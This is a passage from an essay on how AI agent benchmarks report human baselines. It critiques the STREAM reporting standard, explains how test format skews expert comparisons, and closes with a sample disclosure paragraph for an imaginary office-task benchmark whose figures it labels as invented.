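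The comparison on the virology test is flawed, as Reed and colleagues disclose, because the experts had to select every correct answer while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose only one, which is considerably easier. The format can make a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when choosing one answer, but 44% and 35%, respectively, when selecting all the correct ones. A human score is therefore useful only with a description of the test people took.

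Three reports from one spring are weak evidence about the whole industry, and all of them came out before STREAM existed. The ratings also required judgement, and all three raters had helped write STREAM. However, anyone can check the reports to confirm that the human scores are missing.

### Whether the rules suit agent benchmarks

According to STREAM, extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. Its rules on participants, time, resources and incentives would work for agent benchmarks with little change, and would add detail that existing checks lack. For example, BIRD and Cybench each earn the point for human results in the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, although neither reports any measure of statistical significance.

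For long tasks, readers should also know how many tasks each person attempted, how the benchmark's makers chose those tasks, and how agents scored on the same ones. They also need to know what happened when someone gave up, whether participants could use AI, and whether the grader had ever rejected correct human work.

The rules for benchmarks without human data need more revision. STREAM accepts cost as a reason for having no human baseline, and gives full credit if a rough estimate supports it. Gill and colleagues' $5,000 estimate for KNOWS would probably qualify. But at the same $15 an hour, one attempt at each of 30 random KNOWS tasks would have cost $1,350. A version of STREAM for agent benchmarks should therefore require makers to explain why even a small sample wasn't feasible.

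STREAM also accepts that a human baseline may be uninformative when tasks are trivially easy for people. Assuming that tasks are this easy is risky when they take hours, since skilled professionals failed nearly four in ten attempts at METR's tasks.

A comparison with a stronger model is also less useful in an agent benchmark than in a safety report, where it can show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. In a benchmark it shows only which model is better, so it can't replace evidence about people.

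Borrowed human data can be a better reference point if the makers explain where it came from. *CogArena* has 31 baselines for individual measures, 24 of them taken directly from data that the original researchers released. Its makers set four targets themselves. An appendix lists each task's source and its differences from the original study. But few long office tasks have earlier human results to borrow.

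### A model disclosure

Many agent benchmarks have only solvability checks and estimated times. Their makers can still prevent most misreadings with one paragraph. The example below is for an imaginary benchmark of 120 office tasks, and all its figures are invented:

> This benchmark has no human baseline, so its scores do not show how agents compare with people. Two annotators who had not written the tasks completed all 120 and confirmed that the grader accepted their results. The makers revised 31 tasks during this process, so the annotators' attempts do not provide a human success rate. The annotators estimated the task times (median 2 hours, mean 2.5 hours) without timing their work. At $75 an hour, one professional attempt at every task would cost about $22,500, or about $5,600 for 30 random tasks. The project had donated computing credits but no money to pay participants. An agent that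 does nothing passes none of the tasks, and last year's best model passes 12%, but neither figure indicates how well people would do. The scores show how often each agent meets all of a task's requirements, and they allow comparisons between agents in the same harness. The main uncertainty is how often the grader would reject correct work by someone unfamiliar with its checks. The code repository lists 30 tasks that the makers drew at random before testing any agent, so that others can collect human results on them.
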